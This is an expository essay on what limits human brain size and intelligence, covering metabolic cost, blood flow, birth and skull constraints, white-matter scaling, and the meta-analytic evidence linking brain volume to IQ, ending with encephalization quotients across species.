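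The brain's energy use could be steady because supply has reached a ceiling, or because hard thinking doesn't need many more spikes. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, argues for something like the first explanation, and adds that anaesthesia cuts the brain's glucose or oxygen use by about 45 percent as people lose consciousness. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how much energy a larger or busier brain would use and whether the body could supply it.

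### Twice the neurons, or twice the spikes

Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but the energy per neuron varied by only about 40 percent. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the species.

At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a human brain with 86 billion neurons needs 516 kilocalories a day, and one with twice as many would need another 516. The 86-billion-neuron brain would therefore run at 25 watts, somewhat above the usual figure of 20. Starting from 20 watts, doubling the neurons would add about 410 kilocalories a day. Either increase is about one modest meal. If the rest of the body stayed the same, the brain's share of resting energy would rise from a fifth (20 of 100 watts) to a third (40 of 120 watts).

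Doubling only the neurons in the cortex would add about 249 kilocalories a day to the brain's energy use. Cortical neurons make up less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, but each uses about 17 times as much energy as a neuron in the cerebellum. The 249-kilocalorie estimate is based on comparisons between species, so it is only a rough guide to how much energy a person with extra neurons would need.

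The energy needed to double the average firing rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the brain's current energy use goes to spikes. Lennie estimates that the cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy, and that 13 percent of the cortex's share goes to pumping ions after spikes. Doubling the number of spikes in the cortex would therefore raise the whole brain's energy use by about 6 percent, which is a little over 1 watt, or 24 kilocalories a day. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 70 percent of grey-matter energy to signalling. If all of that rises in proportion to firing, doubling the rate in the cortex would take about 6 more watts, or 130 kilocalories a day.

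Larger increases soon become unaffordable. Lennie calculated what the cortex would need at higher average rates.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Energy needed by the cortex |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44 percent of what the brain uses now |
| 1.8 | as much as the whole brain uses now |
| 13 | as much as the whole body uses now |
| 100 | 79 times what the cortex uses now |

No diet could support a cortex in which every neuron fired at 100 Hz. But by Lennie's own figures, doubling the average firing rate would take about as much extra energy as concentrating does, so a shortage of energy is probably not the only thing that keeps the rate where it is.

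### Could the blood keep up?

Eating more doesn't by itself deliver more energy to neurons, because the body keeps blood glucose within a narrow range. Low glucose impairs attention and working memory, and high glucose is associated with poorer memory. A brain that used more energy would have to draw more fuel and oxygen from the blood.

The human brain uses about 53 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to Herculano-Houzel's figures. Roughly 750 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute, carrying about 150 millilitres of oxygen, so the brain extracts a little over a third of it. If the brain used twice as much oxygen at the same blood flow, it would extract about 70 percent. Heart muscle extracts that much, but brain cells far from a capillary might run short of oxygen.

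Increasing blood flow would be safer, and the body has the capacity to do it. Breathing air with added carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels and can raise flow by half or more within minutes. The heart pumps about 5 litres a minute at rest and several times that during exercise, so it could easily pump another 750 millilitres a minute. A permanent increase would probably require more capillaries as well. Busier brain regions already have more of them, and blood vessels fill only a few percent of the brain's volume.

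A brain could use twice as much energy without getting much hotter. All 20 watts that the brain uses end up as heat, and most of it leaves in the blood. A litre of blood absorbs about 3.8 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so at 750 millilitres a minute the blood carries away about 48 watts per degree. The brain must therefore be about 0.4 °C warmer than the blood arriving from the heart. A 40-watt brain with the same blood flow would be 0.8 °C warmer, but doubling the flow to supply its oxygen would bring the difference back to 0.4 °C. The body would have to shed an extra 20 watts, which is little compared with the several hundred it sheds during exercise. Blood can't cool the brain below the blood's own temperature, though, so someone with a 40-watt brain would have less margin during a fever or in hot weather if blood flow failed to keep pace.

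So the energy limit on a brain with twice the present power depends mostly on circumstances. Raising the activity of existing neurons is more dangerous, as seizures show. In a seizure, large groups of neurons fire intensely and in step. Animal experiments have found that the brain's energy use can double or triple during a seizure, and that blood flow at first rises enough to match. This is good evidence that the brain's normal energy supply is below its maximum. But more firing does not necessarily mean more thought, since a person having a widespread seizure usually loses consciousness.

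If a seizure lasts longer than about half an hour, neurons can start to die, even in animals that receive plenty of oxygen. The main cause is excitotoxicity, or damage from too much excitation. Glutamate, the chemical that most excitatory synapses release, opens channels that admit calcium as well as sodium. A little calcium is a normal signal, but too much activates enzymes that break down the cell's proteins and membranes. A lack of energy makes this worse because the ion pumps slow down when ATP runs low. The voltage then drifts towards the firing threshold, and neurons release still more glutamate. This is part of how a stroke kills brain tissue.

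Excitotoxicity results from the way neurons excite one another, so it would limit neural tissue even with more food or blood. It doesn't rule out a modest rise in the average firing rate, but nobody knows how large a lasting rise would be safe. Extra neurons firing at ordinary rates would avoid much of that risk, and a well-fed body could power them, but they would have to fit inside the head.

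## How large can a human brain grow?

At birth, the human brain has a volume of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres, less than 30 percent of its adult size. *Take it to the limit* reports that in other primates, a newborn's brain is on average 43 percent as large as its mother's. The mother's body and the child's skull could each keep a human brain from growing much larger, and the brain's wiring could keep a larger one from working any better.

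### Birth and the pelvis

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn used the term "obstetrical dilemma" for a conflict between walking and giving birth. Walking on two legs favours a small pelvis, but a baby with a large head needs a wide birth canal. Washburn suggested that humans evolved to be born early, before their heads grow too large for the birth canal, and that this is why newborns are so helpless.

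Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues pointed out in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012) that human pregnancy is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of a woman's weight. It lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 or 38 in gorillas and orangutans. A human newborn's brain is also 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's, and is small only in comparison with the adult human brain.

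Dunsworth and colleagues also doubted that wider hips make walking harder. In measurements of 15 men and women, the distance between the hip joints did not predict the leverage the hip muscles had to work against. A human baby born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is, would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres. Its mother would need a pelvic inlet about 3 centimetres wider than average, a width within the range found in women today.

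They proposed that the mother's energy supply limits the baby's growth in the womb instead. People can sustain about 2 to 2.5 times their resting energy use, and pregnant women reach twice the resting rate by the sixth month. The fetus needs more energy every week, and on this account labour begins when its needs exceed what the mother can supply. They calculated that by nine months the fetus is about to push her past 2.1 times her resting rate. That is below the upper estimate of 2.5, so it is doubtful that she has reached her limit. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* adds that mothers reach their maximum energy use while breastfeeding, not during pregnancy.

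Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, accept that human pregnancy isn't cut short but argue that the pelvis does face conflicting demands. They reanalysed 348 trials in which a computer model estimated how much energy the hip muscles of 23 women used. Women with wider hips used slightly more, after allowing for weight, height and speed. A wide birth canal also makes the muscles and tissue below it more likely to fail to support the organs above, which can cause incontinence or let the organs slip down. The evidence for this second disadvantage is better because it comes from patients' medical records, although pelvic width is only a minor cause of these disorders.

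The tight fit between a baby's head and the birth canal is probably very old. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* modelled births through three reconstructed pelvises of australopithecines, which were related to early humans and walked upright but had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. On average, the birth canal was too small for a baby whose brain was already about 40 percent of its adult size. *Humans are not unique* found that difficult births are common among placental mammals in general, so walking upright can't be the only cause.

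### Why some babies don't fit

Labour is obstructed in 3 to 6 percent of births worldwide, usually because the baby is too large for the mother's pelvis. Without medical care, the mother, the baby or both often die. In *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (2016), Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues tried to explain why evolution hasn't eliminated the problem.

Let D be the size of the baby minus the size of the birth canal. Larger babies survive better and a narrower canal gives better support, so reproductive success rises slowly as D increases, up to D = 0, where the baby only just fits. Above that, the baby can't get out and reproductive success drops to zero. The best value for an individual is therefore D = 0.

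Babies and pelvises vary in size, so not every birth can be exactly at the edge, D = 0. If the average were there, half of all births would fail. If the average were far below it, almost every birth would succeed, but most babies would be smaller than was good for them. In the model's main example, reproductive success rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation of D, and the best average is 1.7 standard deviations below the edge. If D follows a bell curve, that leaves 4.5 percent of births beyond the edge.

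This matches the observed rate, but the match doesn't test the model, because Mitteroecker and colleagues had no independent measurement of how quickly success rises, and slopes from 0.05 to 0.13 give rates from 2 to 6 percent. The model does show that even weak selection for large babies or narrow pelvises is enough to keep obstructed labour common.

It also predicts that Caesarean delivery will make mismatch more common, because mothers and babies beyond the edge can now survive and pass on their genes. Mitteroecker and colleagues calculated that this has already raised the rate of mismatch by 10 to 20 percent, for example from 4.5 percent of births to about 5. In 2026 Watson, Frémondière and others compared Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013, and reported a change in the predicted direction. KLI's *Over the edge* (2026), a notice from the research institute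 of which Mitteroecker is president, calls this strong support. But diets also changed over those four generations, and Grunstra and colleagues themselves note that when living conditions improve quickly, babies grow larger a generation before their mothers' pelvises do. Comparing two countries a century apart can't easily separate the effects of better food from those of evolution.

Another prediction is that women born by caesarean will be more likely to need one themselves. The University of Vienna's *Risk of Caesarean section is heritable* reports studies in which their risk was up to twice as high. Families also share diets, body weights and attitudes to surgery, so this is only modest support.

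### What caesarean delivery changes

More than one in five births worldwide are by caesarean, and nearly one in three in the United States, according to *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’*. The width of the pelvis now limits the size of a baby's head only where the operation is unsafe. The mother's energy supply may also set a limit, which a caesarean would not remove.

Neither limit applies directly to the adult brain. If an adult brain had twice today's volume, or 2,700 cubic centimetres, and the newborn's share stayed at 28 percent, the newborn's brain would be about 756 cubic centimetres. As a sphere, it would be 11.3 centimetres across instead of 8.9, so most such babies would need a caesarean. But the brain could be its present size at birth and grow more afterwards. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that the adult brain could expand without any radical change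 in how the fetus develops.

A brain that grew from 375 cubic centimetres at birth to 2,700 would have to add about 2,300, compared with a little under 1,000 in today's children. It would need to grow more than twice as fast or for longer, and longer growth might conflict with the way the skull closes.

### The skull

A newborn's skull is made of separate plates of bone, joined by seams of fibrous tissue called sutures. As the brain grows, it stretches the sutures, and new bone forms along the edges of the plates, so skull growth mostly follows brain growth. In babies with hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the head, which can become far larger than normal.

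Sometimes a suture in the skull fuses too early. The skull then can't widen across that seam, so it grows more in other directions and becomes misshapen. Pressure on the brain can also rise. Surgeons treat this by cutting and reshaping the bone, often in the first year of life. This can give a growing brain more space, but it is a serious operation.

The brain reaches about 90 percent of its adult volume by age six. One of the sutures, the joints between the skull bones, runs down the forehead and normally closes in infancy. The other main sutures don't fuse until adulthood, long after they have stopped allowing much growth. The skull could probably grow to fit a larger brain that developed on the usual schedule. Nobody knows whether the sutures would keep up with a brain that kept growing quickly through the teenage years.

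An adult's brain has little room to grow because the skull is rigid. Some of the fluid around the brain can move out to make room for a little extra tissue. After that, each added cubic centimetre raises the pressure more than the last, until the pressure squeezes the blood vessels and cuts off the brain's blood supply. Surgeons sometimes remove part of the skull to relieve pressure from swelling, so a larger artificial skull is conceivable, but the extra tissue would still have to be connected to the rest of the brain.

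### Why wiring takes up a growing share

As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter. Hofman reports that white matter makes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans. Its share of the cerebrum alone, which excludes the cerebellum and brainstem, rises from about a third in small primates to 48 percent in humans, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*.

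In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski explained this with geometry. If every patch of cortex sends out the same number of long axons, and these axons are equally thick in small and large brains, then twice as much cortex needs twice as many axons. Each axon also has to go farther, because a brain of twice the volume is about 1.26 times as long (the cube root of 2). Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5, so white matter grows as grey matter to the power of 4/3. The cortex also gets slightly thicker in larger brains, so its area doesn't quite double. This lowers the exponent to about 1.23, close to what Zhang and Sejnowski found across mammals.

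This calculation assumes that the number of long axons per patch of cortex stays the same as the brain grows. Keeping each patch connected to the same fraction of the others would take far more axons. Connecting each of U patches to every other by separate fibres takes U × (U − 1) fibres, so doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the number of fibres. Real brains avoid this by connecting each patch to a smaller fraction of the others as they grow. Hofman estimates that each small module of human cortex is connected to about a thousand others, and that a signal from one module can reach any other in about two steps. If each of those thousand modules connects to a thousand different ones, a signal can reach a million modules in two steps. Doubling the number of modules would therefore barely increase the number of steps if the connections were spread widely, although many of the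 brain's connections go to nearby areas.

The space a brain needs also depends on how its neurons pack together, which varies between groups of animals. According to the scaling exponents in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, doubling the number of cortical neurons makes the cortex about 3.1 times as large in rodents but only about twice as large in primates, the group that includes humans.

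### Delays and specialisation

Signals between the two halves of the brain travel some of its longest paths. In 1994, James Ringo and his colleagues suggested that in larger brains these signals take too long for tasks that need many quick exchanges, so doing the whole task in one half is faster. Larger brains should therefore have more specialised halves, with relatively fewer connections between them.

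Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues tested this in people in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*. In both sexes, larger brains had stronger connections within each half relative to the connections between the halves. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found a similar pattern across primates, with longer communication paths, more clustering and greater differences between left and right in larger brains. These results concern anatomy, and it is less certain whether the two halves also differ more in function in larger brains. According to *Imaging evolution of the primate brain*, nobody has compared this comprehensively across primates.

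Specialisation isn't necessarily bad for thinking. In most people, for example, language depends mainly on one half of the brain. But if extra neurons work mostly with their neighbours, they may help more with separate skills than with problems that require many parts of the brain to work together.

### Hofman's maximum of 3,500 cubic centimetres

Hofman used the growth of white matter to calculate a maximum useful size for a brain built like ours. He fitted curves to data from monkeys, apes and humans. If V is the volume of the whole brain, grey matter in the cortex grows as V^0.985 and white matter as V^1.241. The subcortical volume, meaning the cerebellum, brainstem and everything else outside the cortex and its white matter, is what remains:

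subcortical volume = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

Here a and b are constants that make the curves fit the data. At first the remainder grows along with the brain. But white matter takes up a growing share, so the remainder peaks at 366 cubic centimetres when the whole brain is 3,575. It then shrinks, and at about 8,750 the brain is all cortex and white matter. Hofman concludes that the brain reaches its maximum processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and that larger brains would become less efficient.

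The calculation assumes that the same curves hold well beyond the human brain. Humans have the largest brains of any primate, so there are no data between 1,350 and 3,500 cubic centimetres. Hofman's curve gives 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter for a brain of 3,000, but it doesn't fit even the human brain perfectly. For a brain of 1,350, it gives about 545, or 40 percent of the brain, instead of the 35 percent he reports.

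The peak also depends heavily on the exponent relating white matter to grey matter. Hofman's two curves imply an exponent of about 1.26. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports 1.18 for 18 primate species (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If the curves still pass through the same point for humans, an exponent of 1.18 moves the peak from about 3,500 to about 9,000 cubic centimetres. At 1.30 the peak is at about 2,800, and at 1.06 it is far beyond the size of any possible head. We therefore can't determine from the data on living primates whether the peak is anywhere near 3,500.

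A bigger problem is that the calculation finds where subcortical volume peaks and doesn't measure how well the brain thinks. The cortex would still be growing at 3,575 cubic centimetres. Hofman takes the decline in subcortical volume beyond that point as a sign that the brain would be worse at integrating information. This is plausible, since the cortex relies on the cerebellum and other deep structures, but he doesn't show how much subcortical volume a given amount of cortex needs.

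He describes two other estimates. One is based on the openings through which axons leave the folds of the cortex. Their total area peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, because deeper folding eventually pinches them. For the other, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick modelled conduction speed and connectivity in 1995 and found that the best size was about twice the present one. In their model, the human brain already has within 20 to 30 percent of the maximum processing capacity, so doubling its size would raise that capacity by only about 25 to 43 percent. These estimates are roughly similar to Hofman's, but they also extrapolate from present brains and assume that the basic design stays the same.

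Some living brains are larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres. An elephant's weighs 4 to 5 kilograms, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. This shows that a brain can function at that size, though elephants aren't primates and their brains follow different rules.

### A brain of twice the volume

A brain of 2,700 cubic centimetres would be below Hofman's maximum. The table uses his curve for white matter and assumes that the brain keeps its shape. The delays are based on a conduction velocity of 5 metres per second, which is typical of long connections in adults.

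| | Present brain | Doubled brain |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume | 1,350 cm³ | 2,700 cm³ |
| White matter | 545 cm³ (40 percent) | 1,290 cm³ (48 percent) |
| Distance from front to back | 15 cm | 18.9 cm |
| Time for a signal to cross | 30 ms | 38 ms |
| Time to cross and return | 60 ms | 76 ms |

The extra 8 milliseconds is about as long as one neuron takes to act on the next. A task that needed constant exchanges between the front and back of the brain would complete about a fifth fewer of them in the same time. Exchanges between neighbouring neurons would be as fast as before, and most connections are short. So the delay would offset part of the benefit of having twice as many neurons, but seems unlikely to offset all of it.

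Faster axons could remove the delay, but they would take up more space. Myelinated axons would have to be 26 percent wider, which would increase their cross-section by 59 percent and add about 760 cubic centimetres of white matter. A brain could instead speed up only its most urgent signals by adding or thickening a few giant axons, like those that seem to keep the two halves of the human brain synchronized. This would take far less space. Larger brains may already have thicker giant axons. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that the largest axon was 9 micrometres wide in a human and 6.5 in a macaque monkey.

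### People with very large brains

Some people have unusually large brains, a condition called megalencephaly. It usually occurs because the cells that produce neurons divide too often, or because too few surplus cells die before birth. *Fetal Brain Development* reports that when megalencephaly is part of a wider syndrome, it can come with autism, delayed development, intellectual disability or seizures that start early in life.

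*Diagnostic Approach to Macrocephaly in Children* reports that many children whose head circumference is two to three standard deviations above average develop normally, and that up to 60 percent of them have relatives with large heads too. Children above three standard deviations typically have a genetic disorder that affects the brain. A large head doesn't always contain a large brain, because fluid or a tumour can also enlarge the head.

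A head three standard deviations above average in circumference is far too small to hold a brain of twice the average size. In adults, one standard deviation is roughly 1.5 centimetres, so such a head is about 8 percent larger around than average and, if its proportions are normal, has about 26 percent more volume. A head with twice the average volume would have to be 26 percent larger around, which is nearly ten standard deviations above average.

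Severe megalencephaly doesn't prove that brains this large can't work well. Many of the mutations behind it overactivate a set of growth signals, the PI3K-AKT-mTOR pathway, which also affects how large neurons become, where they settle and how their synapses work. A child with such a mutation has a brain that is both large and badly built, and the bad construction could cause the disability and seizures by itself. *Physical biology of human brain development* reports that the brain is enlarged but otherwise normal in mild cases, while severe cases can also involve abnormal folding. Known cases are also probably skewed towards people who are ill, since someone with a very large brain and no symptoms may never have a scan.

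The severe cases show that making more neurons isn't enough, because the neurons also have to reach the right places and form the right connections. They don't show what would happen if a larger brain developed correctly. Healthy people whose brains differ in size are better evidence, although the differences between them are much smaller.

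## Do people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests?

Among healthy people, those with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. Early researchers could only measure the outside of the head, but magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later let researchers measure the living brain. The first MRI study of healthy people, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. Most later studies found much weaker correlations.

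### How strong is the correlation?

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, carried out the largest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) so far. They collected 454 correlations between brain size and intelligence test scores. The correlations for overall IQ came from 194 separate samples with more than 26,000 people, and averaged 0.24 in healthy people and 0.21 in patients. The abstract gives a total of 86 studies, but the methods section reports 86 earlier studies and 57 new ones.

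Three earlier meta-analyses had estimated the correlation at between 0.24 and about 0.40, even though they shared much of their data. They differed over whether to include patients or children and how to correct for flaws in the studies. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore ran a multiverse analysis, trying every combination of choices they thought reasonable. They selected the data in 27 ways, with three options each for the participants' age, their health and the quality of the test. They analysed each selection in 16 ways, with four options for expressing each correlation and four for averaging them. The 432 combinations gave averages from 0.10 to 0.37, most of them in the mid-0.20s.

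The positive result therefore can't be due to any single choice. But the 432 combinations shouldn't all count equally, because one that uses only the best tests may be closer to the truth than all the others.

The correlations have also shrunk over time, by about 0.005 a year in healthy samples, or 0.15 over three decades. Such decline effects are common in psychology, and this one probably arose because the early studies were small. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a small study with a significant result has usually overestimated the true figure. Published correlations averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, although a gap that small could be due to chance. Two methods that estimate how many weak results are missing from the literature lower the average to 0.20 or 0.21. Pietschnig and colleagues treat their own estimates as an upper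 limit.

Gignac and Bates (2017) argue in *Brain volume and intelligence* that many studies underestimate the correlation because they measured intelligence badly. A short or narrow test measures *g* with a lot of error, which weakens its correlation with brain volume. They graded the tests used in 32 samples of healthy adults. An excellent test had at least nine subtests, covered three or more kinds of ability and took at least 40 minutes. The correlation was 0.21 with fair tests, 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones. These figures are corrected for range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ from one another less than people in general do.

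But only 565 people took the excellent tests. When Pietschnig and colleagues made the same choices with their larger collection of studies, they found a correlation of 0.34. Without the correction, the correlation was 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. The advantage of the excellent tests roughly halved when the analysis allowed for the year of the study and whether its result came from a publication.

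A single large study avoids most of these problems. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used data from a British health study of people aged 44 to 81 in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. Of these people, 18,426 had a brain scan and at least one test score, and more than 7,000 had a scan and all four test scores. Cox and colleagues estimated *g* from what the four tests had in common, which removes much of the error in each one. After adjusting for age and sex, they found a correlation of 0.276 between *g* and brain volume (95 percent confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300). In earlier Biobank data, the correlation between one of the tests and brain volume was only 0.177.

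This supports Gignac and Bates's view that measurement quality matters, though the result is still well below 0.39. The four tests took only about seven minutes in total, which Gignac and Bates would grade as poor measurement, so a longer set might have given a somewhat higher correlation. When intelligence is measured well, the true correlation is probably between 0.25 and 0.35. About 30 percent of the people in the meta-analysis are Biobank participants, so the two results aren't fully independent.

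### What the correlation means for one person

At a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain volume is one SD above average should score 0.24 SDs above average, which is 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points. This prediction is very uncertain for any one person, because brain volume accounts for only 0.24², or about 6 percent, of the variance in scores. People with brains of that size would have an average IQ of 103.6, but their scores would vary almost as much as everyone else's, with an SD of 14.6 points compared with 15. About 40 percent of them would score below 100. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 percent of the time.

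On average, brain volume accounts for about 0.6 points of a ten-point IQ difference between two people. Pietschnig and colleagues give 0.9, apparently because they took 6 percent of 15 rather than 6 percent of 10.

In the early 20th century, the statistician Karl Pearson estimated that head size accounted for about 1 percent of the differences in educational attainment. *Beyond a bigger brain* quotes his view that it would be "absolutely idle" to predict a person's ability from head measurements.

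### Does size cause intelligence?

Families differ in income, diet and schooling, and any of these might produce both larger brains and higher scores. Siblings share most of these conditions, so researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the sibling with the larger brain also tends to score higher.

*Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, 2000) compared 36 pairs of siblings and found a correlation of essentially zero. Other studies with fewer than 100 people each also found no correlation. But samples this small can't rule out a weak one. If the true correlation within families were 0.18, a study of 36 pairs would detect it less than one time in five. An early study of 28,992 children did find a correlation between head circumference and IQ within families, 57 percent as strong as the one between families.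 But the children were only four and seven years old, so the result might just reflect differences in how fast they were maturing.

Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, repeated the comparison with many more people than the small studies had. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the correlation within families was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, which used head circumference instead of brain volume, it was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so the corrected Biobank figure of 0.276 is a fairer comparison than 0.24. About two thirds of the correlation therefore seems to remain within families.

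Sibling comparisons also rule out an explanation based on how people choose partners. Suppose intelligent people tended to marry people with large brains. Their children would inherit genes for both traits, so the traits would occur together even if neither affected the other. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that this happens with height, because people with higher IQs tend to prefer taller partners. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherited more of the genes for a large brain than a brother or sister did would be no more likely than that sibling to inherit the genes for high intelligence.

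Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores, such as a childhood illness that only one of them had. Lee and colleagues therefore also looked at data from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test millions of places in the DNA, one at a time, for variants that are more common in people with more of some trait. They found a genetic correlation of 0.41 between the volume inside the skull and years of education, which means that variants linked to one tend to be linked to the other. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports a weaker genetic correlation, 0.24, between brain volume and intelligence itself.

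These correlations don't show which trait affects the other, but comparing the effects of individual genetic variants can help. If larger brains make people more intelligent, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in some other way, such as by changing how synapses work. Lee and colleagues measured this asymmetry on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that one trait's genetic effects pass entirely into the other. They found a value of 0.72 in the direction from brain size to education.

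Later data show the same asymmetry. In their review, Lee and Morris report that all 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 151, or 62 percent, affected brain volume in the same direction, when chance alone would give about half. They conclude that brain size probably affects intelligence. James Lee also led the 2019 study, so this conclusion isn't independent. They also acknowledge that the pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants linked to brain size.

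Another study used genetic variants as a natural experiment, since chance decides which ones a child inherits. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher intelligence, while variants for a longer or heavier baby were not. This suggests that brain growth matters more than body growth. The method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through head size, which is doubtful because the genes that brain volume and intelligence share mainly regulate cell growth. Such a gene could enlarge the brain and separately improve how its neurons work.

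Lee and Morris suspect that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. If they are right, a treatment that enlarged the brain without adding neurons in those regions would not raise intelligence.

### Men, women and brain size

Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 SDs, yet Cox and colleagues note that average intelligence differs little or not at all between the sexes. If each SD of brain size corresponded to 3.6 points between the sexes, men would score about 5 points higher on average. Brain size predicts scores about equally well among men and among women, with an average correlation of 0.26 for each in the 2022 meta-analysis.

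Cox and colleagues mention that other properties of the brain may make up for differences in size. Some of men's extra brain volume may also go with their larger bodies and add nothing to test performance. In either case, a large difference in volume wouldn't necessarily produce the difference in scores that the correlation predicts. The correlation describes how brain volume and scores vary together among otherwise similar people. A brain enlarged by a drug or an edited gene, for example, might not follow the same pattern.

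### A brain 50 percent larger

With the within-family correlation of 0.18, a sibling whose brain volume is one standard deviation larger would score 2.7 IQ points higher on average (0.18 × 15), compared with 3.6 points if the correlation were 0.24. This assumes that siblings resemble each other about as much in brain volume as in IQ.

To apply these figures to a much larger brain, we need to know how much brains vary. The average brain in the Biobank study had 1,168 cubic centimetres of tissue, with an SD of 111. Part of that variation comes from the difference between men and women. If half the participants are men and the averages for the two sexes are 1.41 within-sex SDs apart, the SD within each sex is 111 ÷ √(1 + 0.705²), or about 91 cubic centimetres. A brain 50 percent larger than average would have an extra 584 cubic centimetres, which is 6.4 within-sex SDs.

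If each standard deviation of brain size adds 3.6 IQ points, the larger brain would raise someone of average intelligence from 100 to 123. At 2.7 points, it would raise them to 117. About one person in 16 already scores above 123, and about one in eight above 117. Even with Gignac and Bates's correlation of 0.39, the result would be below 140.

These numbers are only a rough illustration. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would have a brain 6.4 SDs larger than average, so there are no healthy people with brains that large to study. The calculation also assumes that each extra SD adds as much as the last, but longer connections and the growing share of white matter could reduce the gains.

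The estimate could also be too low. If brain volume is a poor measure of the number of neurons in the regions important for intelligence, adding neurons there might raise intelligence by more than the correlation with volume suggests. Nobody has measured how the number of neurons in those regions relates to intelligence in living people.

### What else predicts test scores?

Brain scans predict intelligence somewhat better when they measure more than total volume. *Beyond a bigger brain* combined several measurements of brain tissue in 672 older people of similar age. Together they accounted for about 20 percent of the differences in general ability, compared with about 12 percent for total volume alone. A similar model in the Biobank study accounted for 13.6 percent of the differences among older participants but only 5.4 percent among the middle-aged. Some of these measurements detect damage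 that builds up with age, so in older people they may partly reflect lost ability. The 5.4 percent figure is therefore probably a better guide to how much such measurements would explain in healthy young people.

In the Biobank study, the regions whose size was most closely related to *g* included the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, and parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. *Parent–offspring brain similarity* reports that general ability is more closely related to the surface area of the cortex than to its thickness.

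Cox and colleagues also found that *g* was related to the fine structure of white matter, which connects brain regions. MRI can estimate this structure from the way water spreads along the axons. The link with *g* fits an influential theory that intelligence depends on a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and the upper back of the brain. The original evidence for that theory was inconsistent, though, because no region in the network had support from more than 60 percent of the studies reviewed.

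Measurements of individual neurons may predict intelligence better than any brain scan. Goriounova and colleagues found a correlation between IQ and dendrite length that would account for about 26 percent of the variance in scores. But they studied only 25 patients, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume also used a very small sample and found a correlation of 0.51, but larger studies have since found one about half as large.

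## Does brain size explain differences in intelligence between species?

Brain size varies far more between species than between people. A killer whale's brain weighs about 6 kilograms, a chimpanzee's about 450 grams and a raven's about 14 grams. If size alone determined intelligence, killer whales and elephants would be much more intelligent than people. Researchers have therefore looked for better measures, such as brain size relative to body size or the number of neurons in the cortex.

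To test whether brain size explains intelligence, researchers need a way to tell which species are more intelligent. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that no test of general ability works across species the way an IQ test works across people. Most comparisons use a few simple tasks or an informal ranking of species, so even a good predictor of intelligence can only be tested against a rough measure of it.

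### Brain size and body size

Large animals tend to have large brains, whatever they do with them. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as body mass to the power of two thirds. For example, the magazine Sapiens notes that a dachshund weighs about 27 times as much as a squirrel and has a brain about 9 times as large. The encephalization quotient (EQ) compares an animal's brain with the one its body size predicts:

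EQ = brain mass / (k × body mass^(2/3))

The encephalization quotient (EQ) compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size, and a typical mammal has an EQ of 1. Humans have an EQ of 7.4 to 7.8, dolphins about 5 and chimpanzees 2.2 to 2.5. But squirrel monkeys, whose brains weigh only about 25 grams, have an EQ of roughly 2.3, which is within the chimpanzee range. EQ also depends on factors unrelated to thinking. For example, a person's EQ would fall by 37 percent if their weight doubled.

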